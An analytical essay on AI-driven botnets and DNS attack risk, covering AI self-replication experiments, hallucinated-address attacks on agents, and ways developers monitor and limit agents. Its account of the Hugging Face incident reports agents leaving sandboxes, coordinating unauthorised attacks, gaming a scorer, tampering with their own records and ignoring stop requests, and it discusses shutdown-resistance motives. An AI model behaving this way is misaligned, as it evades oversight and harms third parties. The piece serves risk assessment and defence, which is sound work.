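Two groups had already tested the step that Anthropic skipped. University of Toronto researchers Guan, Papernot and their colleagues released their worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in an average run the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

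The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. It could therefore learn about new flaws even though a model that runs on stolen machines gets no updates from its developer. Without the advisories, its knowledge of flaws might be out of date within months.

The researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and they did not try to hide the worm from defenders. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained in his newsletter that they also gave the model custom tools for each stage of an attack, so it didn't have to invent everything itself. The worm's model needs a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The worm could infect a TV box but couldn't run its model there, so it would depend on finding well-equipped servers, which are much rarer than badly secured TV boxes and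 usually have someone looking after them.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, measured how often a model could break into a machine and start a working copy there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The target machines had known types of web flaw. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts on a single data-centre processor. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 81%, but it was installing Qwen's parameters, not its own, which Anthropic keeps private. A successful copy could go on to attack another machine.

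The 33% success rate is compatible with Anthropic's finding, five months later, that models of up to 30 billion parameters could not reliably complete the sequence. A model that fails two times in three isn't reliable, and the two tests used different tasks and hardware. By either result, a self-replicating model that runs on TV boxes is still some way off.

| Experiment | What did the reasoning, and where | What it installed | What made it easier than reality |
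|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Freeman, end-to-end test | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | A small Llama model | Machines left unlocked |
| Guan and colleagues | An open model on captured machines | The worm, with its model where the hardware allowed | Deliberately vulnerable network, powerful processors available |
| Air and colleagues, open models | Qwen models on data-centre processors | Qwen | Hosts chosen for known flaws |
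| Air and colleagues, Opus 4.6 | A private commercial model | Qwen | Hosts chosen for known flaws, private model not copied |

The experiments complement each other, but if a worm must pass three obstacles and each experiment removed a different one, nobody has measured its chance of passing all three. Suppose a model gets into 20% of real devices, sets itself up on 50% of those, and then runs well enough to attack again on 30% of those. Only 3% of its attempts would produce a working successor, so any one of these rates alone would overstate the threat.

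### What AI would change about a botnet

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts they will be as new as Anthropic suggests. He told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that Mirai, the botnet behind the 2016 attack on Dyn, already infected routers and cameras with different kinds of chip, but a person had to adapt the malware for each kind. AI could take over that work, which would "change the economics between attackers and defenders" without giving attackers new abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic has shown this convincingly, because the break-in in its test was trivial.

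AI could still make botnets much larger by making malware cheaper to adapt to new devices. Operators now concentrate on devices that exist in large numbers of identical units, because adapting malware to a rare model of doorbell isn't worth a week of an expert's time. If an AI could do it for a few dollars, thousands of rare models would become worth attacking, and together they might include many millions of machines. This is the most plausible way for AI to raise the number of recruits, but none of the experiments tested it on real products.

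Bailey also disputes the word "self-replicating", because a model that spreads its parts over several machines doesn't copy itself whole onto each one, as a classic worm does. He expects a real AI botnet to look more like a dropper, malware that gets a foothold and then installs other code. Each device would hold only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an innovation specialist at a Swiss business school, made much the same criticism of the Palisade experiment, calling the result "more a worm with a planner attached".

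This difference in design hardly reduces the danger of a flood against the DNS, because a camera can send junk traffic whether or not it holds any part of a language model. A dropper would be more practical, since the small program fits on almost any device and the few machines that run the model could direct all the others. But it would also have a weakness that Anthropic's replicator is supposed to lack, because if only a few thousand machines can do the reasoning, defenders can concentrate on finding those.

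Ciaran Martin objected that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He is right that the TV-box experiment shows only that the hardware can run a model, which doesn't mean a model could take over the devices. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver acknowledged that Anthropic had worked in controlled conditions, but still found it worrying that a worm might improvise its way into devices. Neither gave a probability. Jessica Ji, who took the scenario seriously because of recent incidents with AI agents, said only that its likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", according to Geo News.

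Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI developers and governments, came closest to agreeing with Anthropic. He told Engadget that he would have started to worry seriously around summer 2027, a little later than Anthropic, but acknowledged that the company may know more than he does. He also doubts that developers can make open models refuse this kind of work. EquiStamp found that practically every published method of removing a model's safeguards works. If he is right, releasing a small model that can replicate itself would be hard to undo, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

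Anthropic has commercial reasons to publicise dangers in openly available models, which compete with its own, and it filed to sell shares to the public soon after the post. That is a reason to want the experiments repeated independently. Anthropic's commercial interests don't explain away the Toronto results, which came from academics four months earlier.

### How fast a botnet grows

The usual first model of a spreading worm is

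N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

where N₀ is the number of infected machines at the start, b is the number of new machines that each infected one recruits per day, d is the fraction of infected machines removed per day, and t is the time in days. Owners remove machines from a botnet by restarting, updating or unplugging them, and internet providers by blocking them.

If each machine recruits one other every two days (b = 0.5) and a fifth of the machines drop out each day (d = 0.2), the botnet grows at a rate of 0.3 per day and doubles every 2.3 days. It takes ln(10,000) / 0.3, or about 31 days, to grow from 100 machines to a million. Growth stops if defenders raise d to 0.5, and the botnet shrinks if they raise it further.

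The ratio R = b/d gives the average number of machines that one infected machine recruits before it drops out. A botnet grows only if R is above one. If a model succeeds in 33% of its attempts, as Qwen3.6-27B did, each copy needs more than three attempts before someone removes it for the botnet to grow. At a 6% success rate, it needs about 17. A worm with a low success rate can therefore still spread if it has enough time and targets, so it is important to remove infected machines quickly.

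Mirai gives an idea of how fast ordinary malware can spread. The 2017 study *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* found that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and at first doubled about every 75 minutes. It got into them by trying a short list of factory-set passwords.

| Case | Doubling time | Time from 100 machines to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai's early growth, if it had continued | 75 minutes | 17 hours |
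| Toronto worm's average over a week | 1.6 days | 21 days |
| Example with b = 0.5 and d = 0.2 | 2.3 days | 31 days |
| A replicator that doubles weekly | 7 days | 93 days |

The Toronto figure comes from treating the average run as growth from one machine to 20.4 in seven days, a rate of 0.43 per day. The worm may have grown faster at first and then run short of targets, but the targets were unusually easy, so the row is useful only as a rough comparison.

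Anthropic expects a replicator on household devices to take days to double, which would make it dozens of times slower than Mirai was at the start. The TV-box experiment suggests that doubling may take even longer. Its fifteen boxes produced 34,000 tokens a day, or about 2,250 per box. To reach b = 0.5, the model would have to infect a new box for every 4,500 tokens it wrote. If an infection took 50,000 tokens, b would be 0.045. The network would then need about 15 days to double even if it never lost a machine, and it would grow only if boxes stayed infected for more than 22 days on average.

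This limit applies only if the model has to reason about every device separately. Once an AI had worked out how to infect one type of TV box, it could leave the other million identical boxes to ordinary malware, which needs no tokens. The botnet would then grow in bursts, slowly while the AI looked for a way into each new type of device, then rapidly as the malware spread to all the devices of that type. Bailey's division of labour between AI and conventional malware is therefore a greater danger to the DNS than the pure replicator in Anthropic's warning, at least until small models run much faster.

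### How many machines it can hold

Exponential growth ends when a worm begins to run out of targets. At its early speed, Mirai would have gone from 65,000 devices to a million in another five hours. Instead it settled at 200,000 to 300,000 for some time and later peaked at about 600,000. To allow for this, let K be the number of devices that the worm can reach and infect. As the infected share N/K rises, more of the worm's attempts hit devices it already has, so the recruitment rate falls to b × (1 − N/K). Growth stops when this equals d, at

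N* = K × (1 − d/b)

With K at two million, b at 0.5 and d at 0.2, the botnet levels off at 1.2 million machines, losing 240,000 a day and recruiting the same number. If defenders double the removal rate to 0.4, it levels off at 400,000, a third of its former size. The formula assumes that a cleaned device can be reinfected, as a restarted TV box with the same flaw can. A permanent repair also lowers K.

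Infecting machines faster has a limited effect on the botnet's final size. If b rises tenfold from 0.5 to 5 while d stays at 0.2, the botnet grows from 1.2 million to 1.92 million machines, because it can't exceed K. If an AI could instead infect twice as many kinds of device, raising K to four million, the botnet would reach 2.4 million machines at the original speed. A claim that AI will build a botnet of tens of millions of machines therefore depends mostly on K, and supporting it would require tests on many different commercial devices.

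AI might also help a botnet keep its machines. A worm that carries its own model doesn't lose everything when police seize a server, so a sudden collapse like Kimwolf's becomes less likely. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes from the Toronto experiment that the worm might continue after defenders had removed the original attacker. But the paper adds that patching, isolating infected machines, dividing networks into closed-off parts and cancelling stolen passwords would still stop it from spreading. The lack of a central server therefore protects the botnet against one large loss, but the small daily losses covered by d in the formula would continue.

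A model could also lower d by repairing its own installations or adapting when defenders find a way to remove it. The only evidence close to this comes from Anthropic, whose models passed notes to their successors and got better at setting up new copies. SC Media describes this as learning over generations, but Bailey pointed out that the models themselves did not change, since nobody retrained them. Better notes would help a worm install itself, but we don't know whether they would help it survive an active defence.

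### From laboratory result to working threat

Anthropic projects that small models will be able to replicate by the end of 2026, and that small replicators carrying their own parameters will follow soon after, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Amodei's dates for a takeover, March to September 2027, leave three to nine months after small models gain that ability. A botnet that doubled weekly could grow from 100 machines to a million in three months, but it would have to recruit machines faster than it lost them throughout.

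The Palisade results give the projection some support. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model when released in August 2025, scored 0% on the replication task, and by May 2026 a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone could download scored 33%. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said his company will probably release an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Better large models often lead to better small ones, but a TV box's hardware would still limit how fast it could run them.

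Criminals have been slower than the laboratories. The same Axios article, from June 2026, quotes a researcher who found that much of the AI-generated malware then circulating wasn't very good, and that few attackers had the skill to use AI on a massive scale. In October SC Media noted that no fully rogue replicator yet existed. The deadline for Anthropic's projection has not passed, so this absence is only slight evidence against the projection.

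The most informative new experiment would test whether a small model can break into household devices exactly as sold, copy itself onto them, run there, and keep spreading after the researchers disconnect every other computer. The researchers would also remove infected devices at a steady, realistic rate and measure R. An R above one would be much stronger evidence than another record number of machines on an open network. Success on dozens of different products would show that K was growing too.

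Outside the laboratory, network operators may notice a replicating model because copying it requires large downloads. TechRadar lists multi-gigabyte downloads to newly infected devices and unusual traffic between machines among the signs Anthropic expects. Volume alone proves little for a TV box, which downloads gigabytes of film every evening, but the same volume would be suspicious for a doorbell or an oven. Investigators could confirm the suspicion by finding parts of a model on several infected devices and showing that they worked together.

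A takedown would also be a good test. If police seized all of a botnet's known servers and the number of infected machines kept rising, the botnet must have another way of recruiting. That alone would not show that an AI was running it, because peer-to-peer botnets can survive such seizures too. If the botnet also began to infect kinds of devices that its original malware couldn't infect, with no sign of an operator releasing new code, an AI would be a much more likely explanation. AI-written code in a malware sample would be weaker evidence, since a person may have asked a chatbot to write it and done everything else by hand.

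A replicator could try to avoid notice by sending less traffic and attacking fewer devices, but this would slow its growth. At b = 0.05, for example, defenders would need to remove only one infected machine in 20 each day to stop it.

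## Judging who or what would direct an attack

A botnet attacks the DNS only when a person or an AI chooses a target and starts the flood. In every well-documented attack so far, people have chosen the target. Some attackers now get help from AI, and others have taken over AI systems they don't own. An AI attacking the DNS on its own initiative would be new, but in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

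### People who use AI

Anyone can rent a DDoS attack from a website. NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm*, which covers the second half of 2025, claims that AI has become an "operational reality" in these services. It describes chat assistants that would let a customer who knows nothing about networks request an attack in plain language, such as disrupting a site during European business hours. The assistant works out the method and timing, and suggests what to try next if the attack fails.

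The evidence for this is thin. NETSCOUT names only one assistant, on one site. It also reports a 219% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools on underground channels and a 52% rise in discussions of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. These figures measure talk, some of which is presumably advertising. NETSCOUT doesn't attribute any measured attack to a chat assistant. It recorded about as many attacks in that half-year as in the previous one, although a tool that turned large numbers of beginners into attackers should have raised the count.

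The total later rose from 8.1 million to 9.1 million in the first half of 2026. But Help Net Security, summarising NETSCOUT's next report, describes for-hire services that run on preset forms and control panels. Every service that NETSCOUT reviewed had a form preset to a single 60-second attack. Beginners can already launch an attack from such a form, so a chat window adds little for them.

AI advice could make more difference to the choice of target. Of the 13 root identities, A was attacked most often in 2025, and NETSCOUT suggests that attackers may pick it because it comes first in the alphabet. AI could help attackers who choose that way to pick better targets. Other attackers already plan carefully without any known help from AI. The group Keymous launched more than 30% of its attacks at around 06:00 UTC, to coincide with the morning rush in North Africa and the Middle East. Its attacks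 peaked at 11.8 Gbps when it worked alone and at 44 Gbps when it worked with another group.

AI developers have documented criminal use of their models independently of NETSCOUT. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the case closest to building a botnet, in which accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to develop malware and the command infrastructure to control it. A botnet needs both, but so does a gang that steals passwords, which these accounts were also working on. In the same month, OpenAI (2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive capabilities from its models.

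Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The figure doesn't show how much of the malware was meant for botnets. Anthropic found that orchestration, the ability to make AI carry out many parts of an attack together, now distinguishes the most dangerous users, and technical skill no longer does. If that is right, it matters for botnets, because much of an operator's work is coordinating small jobs.

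Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a later report on cases up to August 2026, does not include DDoS among its seven areas of harm. The cyber cases CyberScoop highlights from it are an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits, and several data breaches.

This is only weak evidence that botnet operators aren't using AI. A developer sees only what happens on its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation. An operator who got a chatbot's help with a piece of code and launched the flood from his own server would look like a programmer to the chatbot's developer. Police records could show what developers miss, but NETSCOUT mentions police operations against DDoS groups without connecting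 them to AI.

### Hijacked AI servers

A campaign that began no later than November 2025 offers better evidence, because the attackers used AI and also hijacked computers that run it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how criminals took over clusters running Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray's developers intended it for closed networks, but many users leave it exposed to the internet. The attackers then used the hijacked clusters to search for others to infect. Leftover comments in the malware suggest that a language model wrote parts of it.

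People directed this botnet, and the AI models on the captured machines played no part in running it. The attackers wanted the hardware, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also used a DDoS tool, possibly against rival mining pools. The tool ties up a server's capacity to hold connections open. Most DNS queries don't use such connections, so the tool's use is weak evidence of how the botnet would perform against the DNS.

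If each machine in that cluster could upload at one gigabit per second, the cluster could send 1 Tbps, but Lumelsky and Elbaz didn't measure its traffic. The attackers held their use of the processors to about 60% so that the owners wouldn't notice, and a flood of that size would have exposed them.

Lumelsky and Elbaz, whose employer Oligo Security sells protection against such attacks, also found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Attackers had compromised only some of these, and some were decoys set up by researchers. The figure therefore counts the servers attackers could try and doesn't measure the size of a botnet.

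The attackers recovered quickly when they lost the accounts they used to distribute malware. GitLab, a site where programmers share code, removed their account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account within two hours. Blocking the accounts didn't secure the exposed servers. Only the servers' owners could do that, by putting them behind a firewall and requiring a login.

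### Agents tricked into installing software

An attacker can also reach ordinary computers through the AI agents that people run on them. When a user asks an agent to install a popular program by name, the model may get the program's online address wrong. Models from different companies often make the same mistake, so an attacker who predicts the wrong address can put malicious instructions there and wait for agents to fetch them. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* calls this "HalluSquatting" and compares it to registering misspelled web addresses to catch people who mistype.

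*Beware of Agentic Botnets* reports tests of nine agent applications, with 10 or 20 runs for each combination of application, model and attack. An attack succeeded if the agent fetched the wrong resource and then carried out the instructions planted there. In one test of the coding assistant Cursor, the agent fetched the wrong resource in 7 of 20 attempts and followed the instructions in 5 of those 7, a success rate of 25%. Attacks succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts against coding assistants and in 40% to 100% against more general AI assistants.

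With so few trials, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 42%. The researchers also published only harmless files online and kept the malicious versions on their own test machine, so they didn't test whether the platforms' malware scanners would catch the malicious files. They argue that their findings are probably a lower bound on real-world exposure. This is reasonable for the number of vulnerable applications, since they tested only a few, but the success rates could well be lower on a platform that removes malicious files quickly.

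The researchers did not build a botnet. The most popular AI assistant add-on they tested had about 212,000 installations. Even if an attacker had diverted every one, the resulting botnet would have been about a tenth the size of Kimwolf at its peak. An attacker would therefore need many popular targets to gather millions of machines, and each added target is another chance for someone to notice.

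Agents made far fewer mistakes when they searched for a program before trying to fetch it, so a fairly simple remedy is for their makers to require this step. Platforms can also register the likely wrong names themselves and redirect them to the real program.

### Agents acting outside their instructions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without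 permission. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and others recruited helpers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack joined in. But they also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop, and the 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of all those launched.

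METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that they were looking for the test's answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the code they needed to pass but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

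The incident is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack for days without a person in charge. It is much weaker evidence about botnets, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and activity on the board fell sharply when many of their runs ended. They also broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and software flaws, and they weren't trying to overload it.

An event a week earlier, on 4 July, more closely resembled a denial-of-service attack. Heavy traffic from agents knocked out an internal OpenAI server that supplied them with software. The outage was accidental, and the agents were themselves using the server to exchange messages.

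### Whether an AI would want to disable the DNS

People have plenty of motives for a DDoS attack, including money, politics and revenge. An AI pursuing some goal of its own would usually need the internet to achieve it, so disabling the internet would be self-defeating. Let V be what network access is worth to the AI, λ the share of that value it would lose in the attack, and B what it would gain from the disruption. The attack is worthwhile only if

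B > λV.

If V is 100 and the AI would lose 80% of its access in the attack, the gain must exceed 80. If it would lose only 5%, a gain of 6 is enough. The argument therefore applies strongly to a long outage of the whole internet, but only weakly to a short outage or one that affects services the AI doesn't use.

The argument is also weaker for the DNS than for the internet as a whole. When name lookups fail, machines that already have each other's numerical addresses can still communicate. A peer-to-peer botnet might lose very little, while an AI that rented computers or sold its work online would lose access to many of the sites it depended on.

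Extortion could make B large while keeping λ small. An extortionist only needs to demonstrate the attack briefly, and must be able to stop it in exchange for payment. An attack meant to distract defenders could also be small, as long as it didn't disrupt the AI's own connections.

Resistance to shutdown is the hardest motive to rule out. An outage might slow down people trying to stop an AI if they were coordinating over the internet. Data centre staff could still cut the power, so the motive makes more sense for a model spread over many captured machines than for one in a developer's data centre. The July incident gives no clear sign of this motive. Agents did tamper with the records of their own actions, but in the reasoning METR saw, they were always trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR did not study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

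The inequality also applies only if the AI acts as a single decision-maker and bears the consequences of its own actions. The July agents did neither. Each agent lost little by sending its own traffic, yet together they brought down a server that all of them were using. To get results that would help the group, some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. A group of agents could therefore cause an outage that hurt its own goals, or sacrifice some of its members to cause one.

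An AI does not need a motive of its own if it will adopt someone else's. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline. A person who could post on such a board might be able to redirect the agents in the same way. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. An agent that is trying to prevent harm can therefore also cause disruption.

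Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His remark is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a deliberate attack on the DNS, but not about the risk of an accidental one.

### What AI developers can prevent

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can control who uses it and for what. The developer can reserve the strongest hacking abilities for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and use classifiers to look for misuse in everyone else's requests.

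But banned users often come back. Anthropic found one reseller network that used more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts to give companies access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. That is about 24 times as many accounts as Anthropic's year-long analysis of cyber misuse covered. The network's customers wanted to copy Claude's abilities, but a botnet operator could buy access in the same way.

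Monitoring can also catch agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI had a system that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on the July tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and controls that it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI produced both results itself, after it knew what to look for.

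Staff also have to act on alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs. In late May, about eight weeks before a security alert led to the attack's discovery, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That is fast enough to interrupt agents that spend days recruiting machines, but far too slow to stop a flood that lasts 35 seconds.

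Limits on outbound traffic work faster because they don't depend on anyone recognising an attack. If a developer capped every agent at 10 Mbps, 1,200 agents could send at most 12 Gbps. In August 2025 the A root received a flood of 21 Gbps without visible effects for users, according to NETSCOUT. But a cap doesn't stop agents from directing a botnet of machines elsewhere, since commands need very little bandwidth. To prevent that, the developer has to block the connection altogether. OpenAI has added more barriers between its riskier tests and the internet since July.

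These measures don't work for a model that anyone can download, because its users run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests, close their accounts or limit their traffic. OpenAI expects openly available models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. For those models, the remaining controls belong to hosting companies, network operators and the owners of the machines an attacker wants to capture.

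| Case | Evidence | Warning signs | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | Criminals used AI to write malware and build command infrastructure; NETSCOUT names one chat assistant on a DDoS-for-hire site but no attack that it ran | Accounts seeking help with malware and command servers; attacks that keep changing as defenders respond | AI developers, police, hosting companies |
| Hijacked AI | Criminals used captured AI clusters for mining and some DDoS attacks; researchers tricked nine agent applications in tests but built no botnet | Unexplained load or outbound traffic on AI servers; agents installing software from unfamiliar publishers | Cluster owners, makers of agents, code-sharing platforms, cloud providers |
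| AI acting outside its instructions | About 700 agents joined a break-in; agents accidentally overloaded a server; no known deliberate DDoS attack | Agents contacting each other or the internet without permission; services failing under agents' traffic | The developer, if it runs the model; otherwise hosting companies, internet providers and device owners |

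## Finding which parts of the DNS fail under load

In December 2025 attackers sent more than 1 Tbps of traffic to the DNS root, and the root's operators know of no user who saw an error. In October 2016 an attack of about the same size on Dyn, a managed DNS provider, made Twitter, Netflix and dozens of other services fail on and off for hours. The size of an attack therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage, which depends more on how long resolvers can keep using cached answers and whether enough servers stay reachable to give them new ones.

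### The root on 23 December 2025

The December attack hit ten of the 13 root server identities, all except F, G and H. According to Root Server Operators, it came in several waves from widely scattered sources, peaked at over 1 Tbps across all identities combined, and lasted just under ten minutes. Individual operators recorded its start between 15:37 and 15:39 UTC and its end between 15:41 and 15:48, so it may have lasted only about two minutes at some identities.

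Outside probes that constantly check the root showed that the attack affected several root server identities to varying degrees. The operators compared traffic data and watched for a repeat, but took no countermeasures because the attack ended so quickly.

A 1 Tbps attack split evenly among ten identities sends about 100 Gbps to each. The record flood of 31.4 Tbps would send more than 3 Tbps to each, so the December attack doesn't show that the root could absorb everything today's largest botnets can send. Operators generally keep their capacity secret, so outsiders can't tell how many identities would keep answering.

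Outsiders can also miss much of what has already happened. NETSCOUT's *How Botnet-Driven DDoS Attacks Evolved in 2H 2025* counts at least 38 significant attacks on root servers between July and December 2025. It gives the size of only one, a 21 Gbps flood against the A root. That is about 2% of the total traffic in the December attack, which also targeted A, and a fifth of what each target would have received if that traffic had been split evenly. NETSCOUT doesn't call the 21 Gbps flood the largest, but an assessor who assumed it was would badly underestimate what the root has withstood.

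### Earlier attacks on the root

In October 2002 attackers sent pings, simple packets that test a connection, to all 13 root server identities for about an hour. The servers had filters that blocked pings, and users noticed little or nothing. In February 2007 an attack lasting about a day badly affected the G and L identities. F and M also received heavy traffic but were less affected, because anycast spread it over many sites.

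The best-studied attacks lasted 160 minutes on 30 November 2015 and an hour the next day. In *Anycast vs. DDoS*, Moura, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) estimated that ten root server identities each received about five million queries per second, more than 100 times the normal load. They thought the total traffic was between 17.5 and 35 Gbps.

The identities lost between 1% and 95% of their queries. B, which then ran from a single site, did worst, followed by H, which had two. Identities with more sites generally kept answering more of their users. Moura and colleagues report in slides on the same research that some individual sites lost about 99% of queries. Even so, the operators knew of no errors that users could see. The query rate at L, which nobody had attacked, rose by a factor of about 1.7 on the second day, seemingly because resolvers had moved to identities that still worked.

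A flood of queries can fill a server's outgoing link before its incoming one. In the 2015 attack, each query was about 85 bytes and each full reply about 493. By Moura and colleagues' upper estimate, the attacked identities sent about 150 Gbps in reply to 35 Gbps of queries. They would have sent even more if servers had not suppressed many of the duplicate replies.

An anycast site that receives more traffic than it can handle can either keep running and drop some of it, or stop announcing its address, which sends both attack and user traffic to other sites. Suppose a site with 10 Gbps of capacity receives 20 Gbps, and the next site has 100 Gbps of capacity and is nearly idle. The small site should withdraw, because the large one can serve everybody. But if the small site receives 150 Gbps, withdrawing would overload the large site too, so the small site should stay up, even though its own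 users will get poor service.

Operators rarely have the information to make this choice well. Once an attack exceeds a site's capacity, they can't measure how much traffic is arriving, and they often don't know where it comes from. Moura and colleagues therefore consider staying up a good default. The K root's Amsterdam site stayed up in 2015 and lost few queries, but its typical response time rose from about 30 milliseconds to one second on the first day and almost two seconds on the next. Five of the E root's sites seem to have shut down after the second attack.

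The floods also slowed links that root traffic shared with other users. *Pinpointing Delay and Forwarding Anomalies Using Large-Scale Traceroute Measurements* (Fontugne, Aben and colleagues, 2016) reports an extra delay of 15 milliseconds on a link at a Frankfurt exchange, and 7.5 milliseconds on one in a European research network three steps from the K root. At some exchanges, the K root shared equipment with the F and I roots, so traffic aimed at one could slow the others. A K root site in Poland showed no change, while the one in St Petersburg had abnormal delays for 14 hours.

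Fontugne and colleagues call the packet loss at the root servers negligible, whereas *Anycast vs. DDoS* reports losses of up to 95%. Fontugne and colleagues traced the routes of test packets through the network, while *Anycast vs. DDoS* counted unanswered DNS queries. An assessor should rely on the unanswered queries, because they are closer to the service a resolver gets.

We don't know whether the 2015 attackers were trying to disable the root. All their queries were for one .com name on the first day and another on the second. They may have meant to flood those two domains, but a bug in the attack software sent the queries to the root instead.

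### Three waves against Dyn

On 21 October 2016 attackers flooded Dyn for a total of five and a half hours, from 11:10 to 13:20, 15:50 to 17:00 and 20:00 to 22:10 UTC. Much of the traffic came from cameras, home routers and other devices infected with Mirai. Users in Europe and North America, especially in the eastern United States, had trouble reaching many services, including Twitter, Netflix, Spotify, PayPal, Airbnb and the Swedish government's websites. The organisations affected had little in common except their dependence on Dyn, either directly or through another company.

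Dyn reported malicious queries from tens of millions of addresses, although Mirai never had more than about 600,000 devices. Forged addresses may explain part of the difference. Ordinary resolvers may explain some of it too, because they repeat unanswered queries, which can look like an attack from the server's side.

*When the Dike Breaks* (Moura, Heidemann and colleagues, 2018) compares the Dyn attack with the 2015 attacks on the root and suggests that TTLs were a key difference. Records in the root had TTLs of one to six days, while the best-known websites that failed with Dyn used two to five minutes. The size of the attacks could also have explained the different outcomes, since Dyn reportedly received 1.2 Tbps, over 30 times the 2015 estimate for the root.

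The December 2025 attack makes the first explanation less convincing, because it was nearly as large as the attack on Dyn. But it isn't a clean test of the second, because it lasted only ten minutes and the root had about four times as many sites as in 2015. Dyn had about 20 facilities, so 1.2 Tbps averaged 60 Gbps per facility. If only half of the root's 2,000 sites belonged to the ten identities under attack, those sites received an average of about 1 Gbps each.

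An attack on a managed DNS provider is likely to fill the links into individual sites first. Where the links hold, the servers run out of query capacity. The provider's customers then fail together, including those the attacker wasn't targeting. The public notices within minutes, as it did during the attack on Dyn.

### How long stored answers last

If all the servers for a set of records fail, about t/T of the stored answers expire within a time t, where T is the TTL.

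| TTL | After 10 minutes | After 130 minutes (Dyn's first wave) | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 0.7% | 9% | 100% |
| 2 days | 0.35% | 4.5% | 50% |

If the whole root had been down for as long as Dyn's first wave lasted, only 4.5% of cached answers with a two-day TTL would have expired. Cached records with a five-minute TTL would all have expired within the first five minutes of that wave, with 125 minutes left.

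Real caches keep answers less reliably than the formula assumes. For *When the Dike Breaks*, Moura and colleagues set up a test domain and had about 9,000 measuring devices around the world look up names under it through their usual resolvers. When the answer should still have been cached, the resolver fetched it again about 30% of the time. Nearly half of these misses involved large public resolvers, which spread their users over many machines that don't all share one cache, so a device's second lookup may reach a machine that doesn't have the answer.

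Few resolvers shortened TTLs of an hour or less, but about 30% shortened a TTL of one day. A domain holder who sets a very long TTL therefore can't rely on every resolver to cache the record for that long. Popular names probably stay cached more reliably than the test domain, which had no other users whose queries would refresh its cached answers. On one day in April 2017, 87% of the resolvers that queried the root for a particular record of .nl, the Dutch TLD, did so only once, as its one-day TTL allows, but one resolver sent about 21,800 queries.

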